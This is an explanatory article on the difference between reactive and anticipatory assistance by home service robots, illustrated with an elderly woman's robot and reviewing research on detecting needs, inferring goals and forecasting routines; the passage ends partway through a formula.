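# Reactive and anticipatory service robots: when a robot should act on a person's needs

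## What is the difference between reacting to a need and anticipating it?

A service robot does useful work for people outside factories, such as vacuuming a floor, carrying trays through a hospital, or fetching things for someone who finds it hard to get up. Few kinds are available for private homes. Apart from robot vacuum cleaners, the closest thing to a caregiving robot that many older adults own is a voice-controlled speaker, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*, an Associated Press story from June 2026. Manufacturers are aiming for much more capable robots. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, robots competed at making beds, serving drinks and tidying rooms, and The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’* describes one that stopped hanging laundry to collect a package at the door.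 Prices are also falling. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, the average humanoid from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, cost 72% less in 2025 than in 2023. The article still expects the first jobs to be undemanding, perhaps around the home, because a robot that can do a task once is much easier to build than one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years.

Someone has to decide when a robot that can carry a glass of water should bring one. Suppose Ruth, who is 82, lives alone with a service robot. One day she says "water, please", and the robot brings her a glass. Another day she does not ask, but the robot's cameras have not shown her drinking since breakfast, so it brings her a glass at two in the afternoon. On a third day it brings a glass at eleven in the morning, while she is comfortable, because its record of the past few weeks suggests that she forgets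 to drink until mid-afternoon on warm days without visitors.

Ruth gets the same glass each time, but the robot needs very different abilities to bring it. To answer her, it has to understand a sentence. To help at two o'clock, it has to establish that something did not happen, which is harder than it sounds. To help at eleven, it needs a forecast that nobody can verify yet.

### Needs, wants, requests and goals

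A need is something a person requires for her health, her safety or her purposes, whether or not she wants it, notices it or asks for it. A want is something she would like to have or see happen. A request is when she asks for something, in words or by a gesture. A goal is an outcome she is trying to bring about.

A person's needs, wants, requests and goals often coincide, so people use the words loosely, but they differ several times in an ordinary week in Ruth's flat. At two in the afternoon she needs fluid but doesn't want any, and in the evening she wants a second sherry that she doesn't need. On Friday she requests a jug of water for the geraniums, and a robot that takes this as a sign of thirst misunderstands her goal. She also deliberately drinks less from late afternoon onwards so that she can sleep through the night without getting up, knowing that this goal conflicts with her need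 for fluid.

A need is also different from the things that can satisfy it. Ruth needs fluid, which she can get from water, tea or soup. A robot that counts only glasses of water will wrongly detect an unmet need (one that has arisen but that nobody has yet satisfied) if she has already had enough tea or soup.

A robot can hear a request, and it can often work out a goal from what a person is doing. Needs are harder to identify, because the robot has to judge them against a standard that may come from outside the person's behaviour, such as a doctor's advice on how much to drink. Much of the research therefore builds on goals. *Helping People Through Space and Time*, a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, defines assistance in terms of a robot that controls its own actions but remains subordinate to the user's goals. This definition fits the glass Ruth asked for better than the two o'clock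 glass, when she had no goal of drinking anything. To count the two o'clock glass as assistance, we have to say either that Ruth has a standing goal of staying well or that her needs matter in their own right. The second answer raises a moral question about whether needs outweigh wants.

### Three modes of assistance

In on-request assistance, the robot helps only when the person asks. In reactive assistance, it helps once it detects an unmet need, even if the person hasn't asked. In anticipatory assistance, it acts on a prediction, before the need arises or before anyone expresses it.

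These definitions differ in who initiates the help, Ruth or the robot, and in whether the robot acts on a need it has detected or one it expects. People tend to confuse these two differences when they argue about whether robots should "take the initiative". Some object to unrequested help in general, while others object only to help based on a guess.

Whether a robot is reacting or anticipating also depends on how the need is described. If Ruth's need is to relieve thirst, a glass at eleven comes three hours early, so the robot is anticipating. If her need is a cup of fluid every two hours and she last drank at eight, the same glass comes an hour late, and the robot is reacting. Neither description is wrong, so we can't say which kind of robot Ruth has until we specify which need it serves and what counts as leaving that need unmet. The designers make this choice, knowingly or not, when they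 write the condition that sends the robot to the kitchen.

### How aggressive is the anticipation?

Anticipation comes in degrees, and three settings determine how far it goes.

- Lead time is the interval between the robot's action and the moment when it expects the need. A glass at eleven for thirst at two has a lead time of three hours.
- The confidence threshold is the lowest forecast probability at which the robot acts. Suppose the robot puts the probability that Ruth will drink nothing before two at 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6 it brings the glass, and with a threshold of 0.9 it stays where it is.
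- The last setting is the range of needs that the robot covers. It might handle drinks and nothing else, or also meals, medicines, shopping and company.

The first two are parameters in a robot controller that Patel and Chernova (2026) describe in *Robots That Take Initiative* and tested in simulated households. Their planner considers moving an object for the resident only if its confidence in the predicted action exceeds a tunable threshold. It also checks that the predicted moment falls within a lead-time limit, which it learns separately for each action and adjusts according to whether earlier placements succeeded or the resident reversed them. The system covers a modest range of needs, since the robot only moves objects from one place to another.

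The settings pull on each other. Forecasts usually get less certain the further ahead they reach, so a designer who lengthens the lead time and leaves the threshold alone may end up with a robot that hardly ever acts. As the lead time shrinks towards zero, anticipatory assistance starts to look like reactive assistance. (Reactive robots can be mistaken as well. Ruth may have drunk from the bathroom tap, out of the camera's view.)

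I doubt that any single number could usefully measure how aggressively a robot anticipates needs. A robot that puts water by Ruth's bed at nine in the evening, because she wakes thirsty at three nearly every night, acts six hours ahead on very good evidence. If it clears her plate because it predicts she is about to put down her fork, it acts only seconds ahead, but on a guess, and she could easily find that more presumptuous.

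### What other writers mean by "reactive" and "proactive"

None of this vocabulary is standard. Many papers write "proactive" for anticipatory assistance, and "reactive" has at least three meanings. In *When May I Help You?*, a study in which pairs of people worked through an escape room with a humanoid robot, the reactive robot responds only when someone addresses it, so here it would be called on-request. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* (2022) uses "reactive" for systems that respond to either explicit requests or external events, which groups the glass Ruth asked for with the glass at two o'clock. Viswanath and Buschmeier, in *Insights for Proactive Agents*, do much the same for home assistants and robots. They call for a unified ontology (an agreed set of concepts) because each discipline defines proactive behaviour differently. The closest match to the three modes comes from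 an experiment by Baraglia and colleagues on who should take the initiative. As *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes it, the experiment compared help at the user's chosen moment, help after the robot detected trouble, and help whenever the robot could give it.

"Proactive" is a looser term still. A 2024 review of about fifteen years of research tried to define it. As Tanjim, Mayen and colleagues (2026) paraphrase the definition in *The Individual-Targeting Assumption*, it covers robots that take charge in various situations, display anticipatory behaviour, or offer assistance without waiting for a command or a prompt from the environment. Bringing Ruth the glass at eleven clearly qualifies. The glass at two is harder to classify. She gave no command, but five or six hours without a drink is arguably a prompt from the environment, though one could also say that the robot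 took charge. The definition has to be wide to cover a scattered literature. As a result, when a "proactive" robot does well in an experiment, readers can't tell from the label whether it did well because it was early or only because it didn't wait for someone to ask.

Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu, in *Anticipation and Proactivity*, distinguish anticipatory robots from proactive ones. In their experiment, a person starts about five metres from a robot and walks around obstacles to hand it an object. The reactive robot plans its movements towards where the person's hand is now. The anticipatory robot plans towards where a trajectory predictor expects the hand to be 2.5 seconds later. The proactive robot uses the same predictor, but if the person has set off along a needlessly long route, it mentions the shorter one and asks which they prefer. On these definitions, an anticipatory agent accepts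 the future it predicts and prepares for it, whereas a proactive agent tries to prevent that future by prompting the person to act differently. When the 24 volunteers rated how far the robot was merely reacting, they rated the behaviours differently, though the difference between reactive and anticipatory was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

If a robot predicts that Ruth will walk to the kitchen for water and fills a glass before she arrives, it fits in with her plans. If it predicts that she will drink nothing all day and brings her a glass so that she will, it is trying to change what she does. Both are anticipatory assistance because the robot acts on a forecast, but Ruth has more reason to object to the second.

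### Patel and Chernova's three levels

Patel and Chernova propose a more formal scheme, which sorts robots by what they know. They write the robot's choice of action as the output of a policy, a rule that takes in information and returns an action. In slightly simplified notation:

action = π(g, h, s, ξ)

The goal the person is pursuing is g, h is her policy (how she chooses her next step, given her goal), s is the current state of the home, and ξ is the record of what she and the robot have done so far. Removing some of these inputs gives the different levels.

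- Level 0, reactive assistance: π(g, h, s, ξ). The robot knows both the goal and the person's way of pursuing it.
- Level 1, collaborative proactive assistance: π(g, s, ξ). The robot knows that Ruth is making soup, but it has to infer from the record whether she will chop the carrots or boil the water first.
- Level 2, unprompted proactive assistance: π(s, ξ). Nobody has told the robot the goal, and it has to work out from the state of the home and the record what would be useful.

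Patel and Chernova think that a robot can know both the goal and the policy exactly only in rigid settings such as industrial manufacturing, where the goal is fully specified and the person is either absent or follows a fixed order of steps. Ruth's request for water while she sits in her chair comes close, since the robot has its goal and can assume she does nothing in the meantime.

The two o'clock glass is reactive assistance in the sense of the three modes, because the need has already arisen. But nobody gave the robot a goal, so on Patel and Chernova's scale the glass belongs at level 2, the most proactive level, along with the glass at eleven. Their levels measure how much information the robot lacks, not whether it acts early or late. Within level 2, Patel and Chernova do distinguish "goal inference", which means estimating what the person is now trying to do, from "goal anticipation",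 which means predicting goals she has not yet begun.

In this scheme, needs matter only indirectly, through hidden states such as hunger or fatigue that change how much a goal is worth to the person. A prepared meal, for example, is worth more to her when she is hungry. This works well for someone who acts on her needs, but Ruth often doesn't. A robot that learns from her record will learn her habit of drinking too little on warm days just as it learns when she has her coffee. Patel and Chernova's measure of success does give a robot credit for achieving a goal that would otherwise have gone uncompleted, but the robot would have to get the goal of Ruth drinking more from something other than her habits.

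"Reactive" also has an older, unrelated meaning in robot control. Software organised on the reactive paradigm turns sensor readings directly into movements, with no central plan or model of the world. Under the opposite approach, the deliberative paradigm, the robot senses, updates a model, plans and then acts. Hybrid designs combine the two. These terms describe how the robot produces its movements, not what prompts it to help. A robot that waits for Ruth to ask for water may still plan its whole route to the kitchen, and one that forecasts her thirst hours ahead may use a purely reactive routine to stop before it reaches her cat.

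### A robot in New Hampshire

Brian Marquis has dementia and a traumatic brain injury, and his wife Brenda uses a motorised wheelchair. They share their apartment in Durham, New Hampshire, with a wheeled robot called Robbie, a Hello Robot Stretch 4 that a University of New Hampshire laboratory runs. The Los Angeles Times reports that Robbie rolls into the living room several times a day. It asks Brian to say yes or no to exercising now, and if he says yes, its screen switches to an exercise video. It also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water.

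Robbie follows a care protocol that hangs on the couple's wall. It lists exercise instructions, reminders for meals, medicine and the evening routine, and prompts to wash. The washing prompts start only after Brian has entered the bathroom. The meal reminders come at set times, according to GOOD's *A dementia patient and his wife got their lives back*.

The robot reminds Brian about lunch at a set time, without waiting for him to ask or checking whether he has missed a meal. On-request assistance wouldn't work here, because someone who forgets lunch is unlikely to ask for a reminder. The reminder is based on a forecast that people made in advance. They know that Brian is likely to forget, so they put the reminder in a timetable. The washing prompt works similarly, but the bathroom door triggers it instead of the clock. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* describes an earlier assistive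 robot with such rules as "hard-wired", in contrast to a robot that generates its own proactive actions by reasoning about what may happen.

So Robbie's prompts are anticipatory, but fairly cautious in their lead time and the range of needs they cover. They come at about the moment when Brian should eat or wash, and they cover a short list of needs that anyone in the apartment can read on the wall. The confidence threshold hardly matters, because the timetable sets when the robot speaks. The exercise prompt is even milder. The robot starts the exchange without a request, but it only asks a question, and the video plays after Brian has asked for it.

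## How does a robot notice that a need has gone unmet?

Robbie's meal reminders follow a timetable, but a reactive robot has to detect an unmet need before it helps. When Ruth's robot brings the glass of water at two o'clock, the process has four steps.

1. The robot senses the person and the home. Its cameras follow Ruth, her cups and the kettle, and software turns the pictures into a log. The last drink in the log is tea at half past eight.
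2. It compares the log with a reference state, which is a description of how things ought to be. Suppose Ruth's doctor wants her never to go more than five hours without a drink. At half past one she passes that limit.
3. It waits to see whether she copes. Ruth may be about to put the kettle on, so the robot gives her half an hour.
4. It helps or offers to help. At two it brings the glass, or it asks whether she would like one.

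The half-hour wait helps the robot detect whether Ruth's need has gone unmet. If she makes tea during that time, she has met the need herself, and the robot learns this without interrupting her.

### Set points and drives

Psychology has a formal model of the comparison with a reference state. Each bodily variable, such as temperature or fluid, has an ideal value called the set point. The drive to act is the distance between the current state and the set point, and according to the drive-reduction theory that Clark Hull published in 1943, an animal chooses the actions that shrink this distance. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, give a formula for the drive that comes from earlier work by Keramati and Gutkin:

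d(x) = (|x₁* − x₁|ⁿ + |x₂* − x₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the current values, x₁* and x₂* are their set points, and n and m are whole numbers that the modeller picks. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose Ruth is three cups short of fluid and her room is four degrees too cold. With n and m both equal to 2, the drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Three cups of tea would reduce it to 4, for a reward of 1. Warming the room would reduce it to 3, for a reward of 2, so the robot warms the room first. This ranking only makes sense if a cup matters as much as a degree, and the designer can't determine that from the formula.

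The theory is about animals that look after their own bodies. Laurencon and colleagues assume that their simulated agent perceives the gap directly, much as an animal feels hunger, even though it knows neither its exact state nor the ideal one. Ruth's robot can't feel when she is short of fluid, because the body it looks after is hers. It has to be given a set point, and it has to estimate her current state from camera images.

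### Why a drive-reducing robot cannot act early

At eleven in the morning Ruth is comfortable and her fluid is at the set point, so the drive is zero and a glass of water can't reduce it. If the formula counts surplus fluid as a deviation, drinking the water increases the drive, and the reward is negative. A controller that only reduces present deficits will therefore leave the glass in the kitchen at eleven, no matter how many times Ruth has run short of fluid by two o'clock.

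Laurencon and colleagues count this among the major drawbacks of Hull's theory, since animals do eat and drink ahead of a shortage. They write that to explain this behaviour, a theory must also model the environment, its resources, how easily the animal can reach them, and how the animal learns to predict. A 2024 follow-up by Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, gives overeating and addiction as examples of consumption that the theory doesn't explain, so acting without a deficit isn't always prudent.

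The set point itself can stay. In both of these models, the agent's internal state drifts away from the set point even when the agent does nothing, as Ruth's does while she sits in her chair. The agent then tries to minimise the drive added up over its whole future, with later moments counting for less:

J = E ∫ γ^(s−t) d(s) ds

The integral runs from the present, t, onwards, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future, and E is the expected value, which is needed because chance also affects what happens. On this measure a glass at eleven can be worthwhile, because a small surplus now prevents a larger deficit later. But the controller has to forecast how Ruth's state will change over the day.

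A designer can also do the forecasting for a purely reactive robot by raising its set point, so that Ruth should always have a cup in reserve before noon. The robot will then bring her a glass at eleven.

### How often is an alarm right?

Even when a detector is good, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a robot observes Ruth at 100 moments, and she has an unmet need at 5 of them. The detector catches 90% of those needs, so it raises 4.5 correct alarms on average. It also fires at 10% of the other 95 moments, raising 9.5 false alarms. Only about a third of its 14 alarms are correct, because moments without a need are so much more common that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

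The designer can raise the threshold, so that the detector fires only on stronger signs, or make the robot wait longer before it acts. The table compares the two, using made-up but plausible numbers. With the higher threshold, the detector catches 70% of needs and fires on 2% of the moments when there is no need. For the longer wait, we assume that four in five false alarms clear up on their own, while real needs persist.

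| Setting | Needs caught, out of 5 | False alarms, out of 95 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| Higher threshold | 3.5 | 1.9 | 65% |
| Longer wait | 4.5 | 1.9 | 70% |

With the higher threshold, the robot misses one more need in every hundred moments. With the longer wait, it still catches every need it caught before, but later. The longer wait is probably the better choice when someone needs a glass of water, but clearly not when a pan is smoking on the stove.

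Some false alarms are also easy to correct. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019), a paper on consent between people and robots, describes a robot waiter that wrongly infers a diner has finished because he hasn't touched his food in a while. If the robot notices him wave it off or pick up his fork, it can leave the plate where it is. The mistake causes harm when the robot misses those signals too.

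### Detecting struggle

A robot can use a log of drinks to notice thirst, but many needs arise during a task, when it can look for signs of difficulty instead. In *From Detection to Anticipation*, Feng, Wray and Mayol-Cuevas (2025) trained software to detect struggle at each moment of a video, using only the frames up to that point. Struggle here means visible difficulty, such as hesitant hands, repeated attempts or long pauses. The footage comes from the *EvoStruggle* (2025) dataset, in which 76 people tied knots, folded origami, solved tangram puzzles and shuffled cards, repeating each task five times. Annotators marked when each struggle began and ended.

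When Feng and colleagues trained and tested on the same activity, the better of their two models scored between 74% and 83%, compared with about 50% for guessing. On activities missing from the training footage, the models beat guessing by only 4 to 20 percentage points. Stiber, Bohus and Andrist are more optimistic about new tasks. In *Uh, This One?*, they looked for moments when a person is stuck and found that simple models of gaze, head position and hand movement did about as well as large video networks, even on tasks the models had not seen.

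We can't tell from these scores how many alarms would be right in Ruth's flat. Feng and colleagues use a measure that corrects for how common struggle is, and struggle takes up between 25% and 49% of the time in their footage, depending on the activity. If 30 of Ruth's 100 moments were real needs, the original detector in the example would give 27 correct alarms and 7 false ones, so nearly four in five would be right. That share would be far lower on an ordinary afternoon, when most of what she does goes smoothly.

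The length of the footage matters too, because a ten-second clip can't show that someone has gone five hours without a drink. *Are you Struggling?* (2024), an earlier study of struggle, used ten-second clips and acknowledged that they can miss struggles that are obvious only over the whole video.

Other researchers use where a person looks and what she says. Wilson, Aung and Boucher (2021), in *Enabling a Social Robot to Process Social Cues*, recorded 21 people building a Lego pterodactyl opposite a robot, with a black-and-white photograph for guidance and one piece hidden in a pouch. Their software watches for someone who turns to the robot or looks back and forth between it and the task. It converts the duration d of the current look, in seconds, into a score:

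score = min(1, d / 2.5)

A score above 0.5 counts as one of these gaze patterns, so the person must look steadily for about a second and a quarter before the software detects one. A second component classifies speech, with extra attention to question words and negations. A third combines the recent results from both to decide whether the person needs help.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the gaze component doesn't account for whether the robot is talking, so it can't distinguish a person who looks up for help from one who looks up to listen. They concede that it detects the gaze pattern rather than the need. Most detectors of this kind have the same problem because they measure a sign that often accompanies a need but sometimes appears without one.

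### AToM-Bot

A person can also need something unrelated to her current task, such as more light while she reads. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AToM-Bot*, built a robot for such unspoken needs. It has one arm, a wheeled base and two cameras, and it relies on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes in pictures as well as text. The model works through a fixed sequence:

1. It describes the person's face, gaze, gestures and posture, along with the lighting and the objects nearby.
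2. From this it infers her physical and mental state, including what she may be tasting, feeling or intending.
3. It infers what she needs.
4. It proposes tasks that a one-armed robot could carry out with objects that are in the room or probably nearby.
5. It breaks each task into movements, such as going to a bottle and carrying it to the person.

Ding and colleagues staged 16 scenes, among them someone eating spicy food and someone asleep on a sofa. They asked 59 people what the person in each picture needed, then asked them to rate the robot's answers. They rated its choice of needs 6.42 out of 7. The needs it chose had an average similarity of 72.8% to the most common human answer, and this fell to 46.4% when the researchers removed the instructions about inferring mental and physical states. The robot completed its tasks in 69.4% of attempts, ranging from 40% to 100% depending on the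 scene.

For the diner, the similarity was only 28.8% on the need but 96.7% on the solution. People and the robot seem to have agreed on what to bring but not on why. That is good enough for bringing a glass of water, but it could cause trouble when the first solution fails and the robot has to think of another.

The experiment can't show how often AToM-Bot would bother someone for no reason. Every scene contained a staged difficulty, and the prompt requires six needs per picture, so the model can't answer that the person needs nothing. For the diner, it suggested napkins for a possible mess and a spoon in case the chopsticks became uncomfortable. The raters were also onlookers, and the people in the pictures had no chance to say what they needed. Newer models may interpret pictures better than GPT-4V did, but they would not fix these gaps in the test.

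The robot also works from a single still image, which Ding and colleagues list as a limitation. A photograph of Ruth sitting in a chair at two o'clock doesn't show that she last drank at half past eight.

### The Carnegie Mellon waiter

Restaurants are a convenient place to study needs over a longer period, because customers spend an hour or so needing things from a waiter whose job is to notice. The aim of the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Recognizing and Reacting to Human Needs Determined by Social Signals* is a waiter robot that responds both to customers who hail it and to customers who need something but haven't hailed it. Taylor, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) describe the design in *Modeling Human Need for Attention and Interruptibility in Restaurant Scenarios*. The robot estimates two quantities for each table: neediness, which is how much difference help would make to the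 customers at that moment, and interruptibility, which is how receptive they are to it. A couple with empty glasses in the middle of an argument would score high on neediness and low on interruptibility.

The designers also distinguish needs that any robot could plan for, such as menus and food, from needs that arise during the meal, such as a question or growing impatience. Software checks customers' faces and postures for signs of the second kind, and it tracks objects to infer what the waiter did. If the menus disappear after a visit, it treats the order as taken.

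The group took its data from a public webcam at a beachside bar in South Carolina. It could not ask the customers what they wanted, so it planned to learn from the human waiters. It assumed that a table's neediness rises until the waiter arrives and drops afterwards, that the waiter always goes to the neediest table, and that the customers there can be interrupted. The group admits that real waiters get distracted and miss signals. A robot trained on these assumptions might learn to neglect the same tables the waiters do.

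Three years later, Taylor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Activity Recognition in Restaurants to Address Underlying Needs*, annotated five meals for two and found that they couldn't judge neediness from each diner separately, but had to identify a state for the whole table. Their automated classification was preliminary, so the project states the problem carefully but doesn't yet show that a robot can notice needs as a waiter does.

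### Should the robot offer help at all?

Once a robot has detected a difficulty, it still has to decide whether an offer of help would be welcome. In *Should I Help?*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, from Yale and Kyoto, present a framework that compares the usefulness of help with its drawbacks for the person who receives it. These drawbacks include looking incompetent to others, feeling less capable, owing the helper something, and losing a chance to practise. They expect looking incompetent and owing the helper to matter less when the helper is a robot.

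For a task that two can share, they measure usefulness by the time saved:

U = 1/s_h − 1/(s_h + s_r)

Here s_h and s_r are the skills of the human and the robot, measured as the fraction of the task each completes per minute. Suppose Ruth needs 20 minutes to put away her shopping and the robot is equally fast. Working together takes 10 minutes, which saves her 10. If she could do it alone in 5 minutes, the same robot would save her only one minute. If help must save her more than three minutes to be worthwhile, the robot should offer it in the first case but not in the second.

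The formula for usefulness depends on the task. If only one of them can do the work, the robot's help saves Ruth all the time she would have spent on it. When success matters more than speed, usefulness is the robot's success rate minus Ruth's, which is negative if she is better at the task.

Ramnauth and colleagues illustrate the framework with imagined scenes, such as a traveller who looks lost in a subway station, and haven't tested it on users. They leave uncertainty to future work, which is a serious gap for a robot whose alarms are right a third of the time. The rule also treats the burden of help as largely independent of skill, which seems doubtful. Someone who has just begun to find shopping difficult may mind help much more than someone who has always found it easy.

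### Why not wait for people to ask?

Robots would not need this detection if people asked for help when they needed it. San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, tested whether they do. Twenty volunteers each assembled a 32-piece model beside a robot arm that fetched pieces on command. To get people stuck, the researchers hid the 23rd piece in a cardboard box and showed the instructions in grey. Volunteers only had to say "need help" for a human assistant in another room to talk to them.

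Participants were slow to ask for help. They waited an average of 2.1 minutes after realising they needed it, and two never asked. They showed signs of needing help for 28% of the task but spent less than 4% of it seeking help aloud. In the meantime, 70% showed clear frustration or stress, touching their faces, scanning the room or panting. Two people failed to finish, and another two finished without the missing piece.

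In interviews, 13 people mentioned a fear of bothering someone and 7 a fear of judgement. Most expected not to have these fears with a robot, and one said they would ask a robot "much sooner and more often". The delay might be shorter with a robot helper, but the study didn't include one. It was also short and took place in a laboratory. The volunteers knew that they were stuck, but Ruth doesn't notice that she is short of fluid, so she wouldn't know to ask for help.

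The study doesn't support helping at the first sign of trouble either. Signs of difficulty on a step lasted 35 seconds on average. In a task like this, a robot that waited a minute would let many hesitations pass and still arrive well before the typical request. Nine participants worried about help that came too soon, and some thought experts in particular would want a longer wait. Seven preferred hints over full help, such as a robot pointing to the missing piece without fetching it. San Martin and colleagues suggest the robot could first switch on a light to show it has noticed, which leaves the person free to carry on.

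### The price of waiting for evidence

A reactive robot has evidence for acting, because the need already exists or at least appears to. It also acts less often than an anticipatory robot, since people meet many of their needs themselves while it waits. And it can easily explain its actions by describing what has already happened. If it says, "You haven't had a drink since half past eight," Ruth can correct it by pointing to the empty cup beside her bed.

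But the robot's help is always late. The need has to arise and become visible, the wait has to run out, and then the robot has to get to the kitchen and back. The delay usually does little harm when Ruth needs a drink. If she falls, the robot's first clear evidence may be seeing her on the floor. By then it can only call someone or help her up, and a shorter wait wouldn't have prevented the fall.

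People sometimes need help without showing it. Feng and colleagues point out that people can struggle without making a mistake, or confidently carry out the wrong step without struggling. If Ruth takes her evening tablets at breakfast with a steady hand, a struggle detector finds nothing unusual. A robot that compares the tablets with her prescription can catch the error, but it has to check before she swallows them to prevent it.

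## How does a robot forecast a need that has not yet arisen?

To stop Ruth from taking her evening tablets at breakfast, a robot has to predict what she will do. If she has already opened the medicine drawer, the robot can use her movements as a clue. An hour earlier, it has only her habits. But her habits don't help it predict a need she regularly neglects, such as her need for fluid on a warm day. Researchers have developed different methods for these situations, and some recent systems combine them.

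### Inferring a goal from the first step

Goal inference starts with a list of goals that Ruth might have and a probability for each one, the prior. It also needs likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability that she would take a particular action if she were pursuing a particular goal. When she acts, Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

P(action) is the total probability of the action across all the goals, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

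Suppose it is 8 a.m. and Ruth takes a filter paper from the cupboard.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of taking a filter paper | Prior × likelihood | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Tea | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Ruth is 20 times as likely to take a filter paper for coffee as for tea, so the odds of coffee against tea rise from 2:1 to 40:1. The result depends heavily on the likelihoods. If she also used filter papers for loose-leaf tea, so that the likelihood was 0.4 for both drinks, taking one would raise the probability of coffee only slightly, to about 0.66.

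A robot that waits for the cue can be more certain of the need, but it has less time to act. A robot with a confidence threshold of 0.9 has to wait until Ruth takes the filter paper, and by then she is already making the coffee. In a sample log from Patel and Chernova, a simulated resident moves the filter, the ground coffee and the mug within the same ten minutes, which leaves a robot very little to do. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot could set out the coffee things at half past seven, but Ruth would want something else on four mornings in ten.

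Patel and Chernova describe other limits of existing systems of this kind. Designers have to list every possible goal and label past actions with the correct one. The robot can help only with a task the person has already begun, and if the list is long, it may need so many cues to identify the goal that it is too late to help. These systems also use the same goal probabilities for everyone, so they can't use the time of day to predict that a particular person will want coffee at eight. The 0.6 in the example has to come from a record of Ruth's mornings.

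*Two ways to make your robot proactive* infers a person's goal without using probabilities. Its robot calculates the shortest plan from the person's current state to each possible goal, and infers the goal with the fewest actions left. In the paper's simulated example, a person may be preparing for a hike, a walk with the dog, an evening of television or some reading. Each goal takes four steps, so at the start all four tie and the robot does nothing. Once the person picks up a backpack, the hike needs only three more steps, and the robot fetches the water bottle. If the person had picked up the water bottle first, the hike would have tied with television, which also requires a water bottle.

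People can easily follow this reasoning, which is an advantage of logical methods over probabilistic ones. But the rule counts only the steps that remain, not those already taken. If a goal needed only two steps in total, the robot would infer it before the person had done anything.

### Learning where things will move

Patel, Prakash and Chernova (2023), in *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance*, describe a system that learns a household's habits. SLaTe-PRO, as they call it, predicts which objects will move in the next half hour and where they will go. If Ruth's mug usually moves from the cupboard to the coffee machine at about eight, the robot can put it there first. The system works in four steps:

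1. It takes in the location of every object at ten-minute intervals, along with the time of day. Separate recognition software can add a label for the current activity, such as "having breakfast".
2. A neural network compresses the latest changes into a list of 16 numbers. These can capture details that the label leaves out, such as which food Ruth is eating.
3. A transformer, a type of network that can draw on all the earlier items in a sequence, predicts the next list of numbers. It repeats this step to look further ahead.
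4. Another network converts each predicted list into probabilities for where every object will be.

The history in step 3 is useful because someone who had breakfast a few hours ago is unlikely to have it again. An earlier model used only the time and the current positions of objects, so it couldn't account for this.

Patel and colleagues trained SLaTe-PRO on 60 days of simulated life in each of three households and tested it on ten more days. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted movements that happened) with recall (the share of actual movements that the system predicted). SLaTe-PRO scored 0.57 out of a possible 1, and the earlier model scored 0.43. The robot moved nothing in these tests, and the scores fall when it acts.

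Accuracy depends mostly on how regular the resident's routine is. One resident brushed their teeth at almost the same time every day, with a standard deviation of five minutes, and SLaTe-PRO scored 0.97 on the toothpaste. It scored only 0.43 on objects from activities whose start times had a standard deviation of more than an hour. Some choices, such as between cereal and oatmeal, often had no cue in the record. Patel and colleagues conclude that in such cases no model can do better than chance, even with all the data.

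### Asking a question

When the record contains no cue, the robot can ask. SLaTe-PRO chooses its questions by expected information gain:

expected gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the forecast is. The sum runs over the possible answers, each weighted by its probability. Suppose Ruth is equally likely to have coffee or tea. The entropy is 1 bit, and a truthful answer reduces it to zero, so the gain is 1 bit. If she has coffee 95% of the time, the entropy is about 0.29 bits, and the gain can't exceed that. With the threshold of 0.5 that Patel and colleagues used, the robot asks in the first case but not in the second.

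The robot can ask about an activity ("Will you be having dinner soon?") or an object ("Will you have cereal for breakfast today?"). Asking questions raised the overall F1 score from 0.57 to 0.60, and from 0.43 to 0.49 on the least regular activities. But the answers can also mislead the system. When told that the person wouldn't use cereal, it sometimes predicted oatmeal, although the person was going to skip breakfast.

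These gains required many questions. Patel and colleagues describe a daily limit on questions, but their tests allowed one per prediction, and the system asked one for about 18% of its predictions. If the robot makes a prediction every ten minutes from six in the morning until midnight, that comes to about 19 questions a day. The simulated residents also always answered correctly. Ruth might not know at five o'clock whether she'll want supper at seven, and by the tenth question she might be tired of being asked and answer carelessly.

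Patel and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a real Stretch, the same make of robot the Marquises have, with a person acting out a morning routine. The robot got breakfast wrong when the person chose cereal instead of the usual apple, and it corrected the mistake by asking.

SLaTe-PRO is well suited to predicting Ruth's coffee, but it won't predict a glass of water at eleven, because she never has one then. To bring her the water, the robot has to forecast what will happen to her as well as what she will do.

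### Acting because a bad state is coming

Equilibrium maintenance, a method that Grosinger, Pecora and Saffiotti published in 2019, makes this kind of forecast. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* summarises it. The designers have to provide:

- a model of how the situation will develop if the robot does nothing, which the paper calls the free run;
- a desirability function, Des, which gives every state a number between 0 and 1;
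- a list of the robot's possible actions and their effects.

The benefit of an action is the desirability of the worst state that could follow from it. The robot uses this to score each action as an "opportunity". The method distinguishes seven types of opportunity, depending on whether the trouble is present or future, whether the robot should act now or later, and whether one possible future is enough or all of them must qualify. Two of the types correspond to reactive and anticipatory assistance:

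reactive (type 0) = min(1 − Des(current state), benefit of acting now)

anticipatory (type 5) = min(1 − Des(worst state k steps ahead), benefit of acting now)

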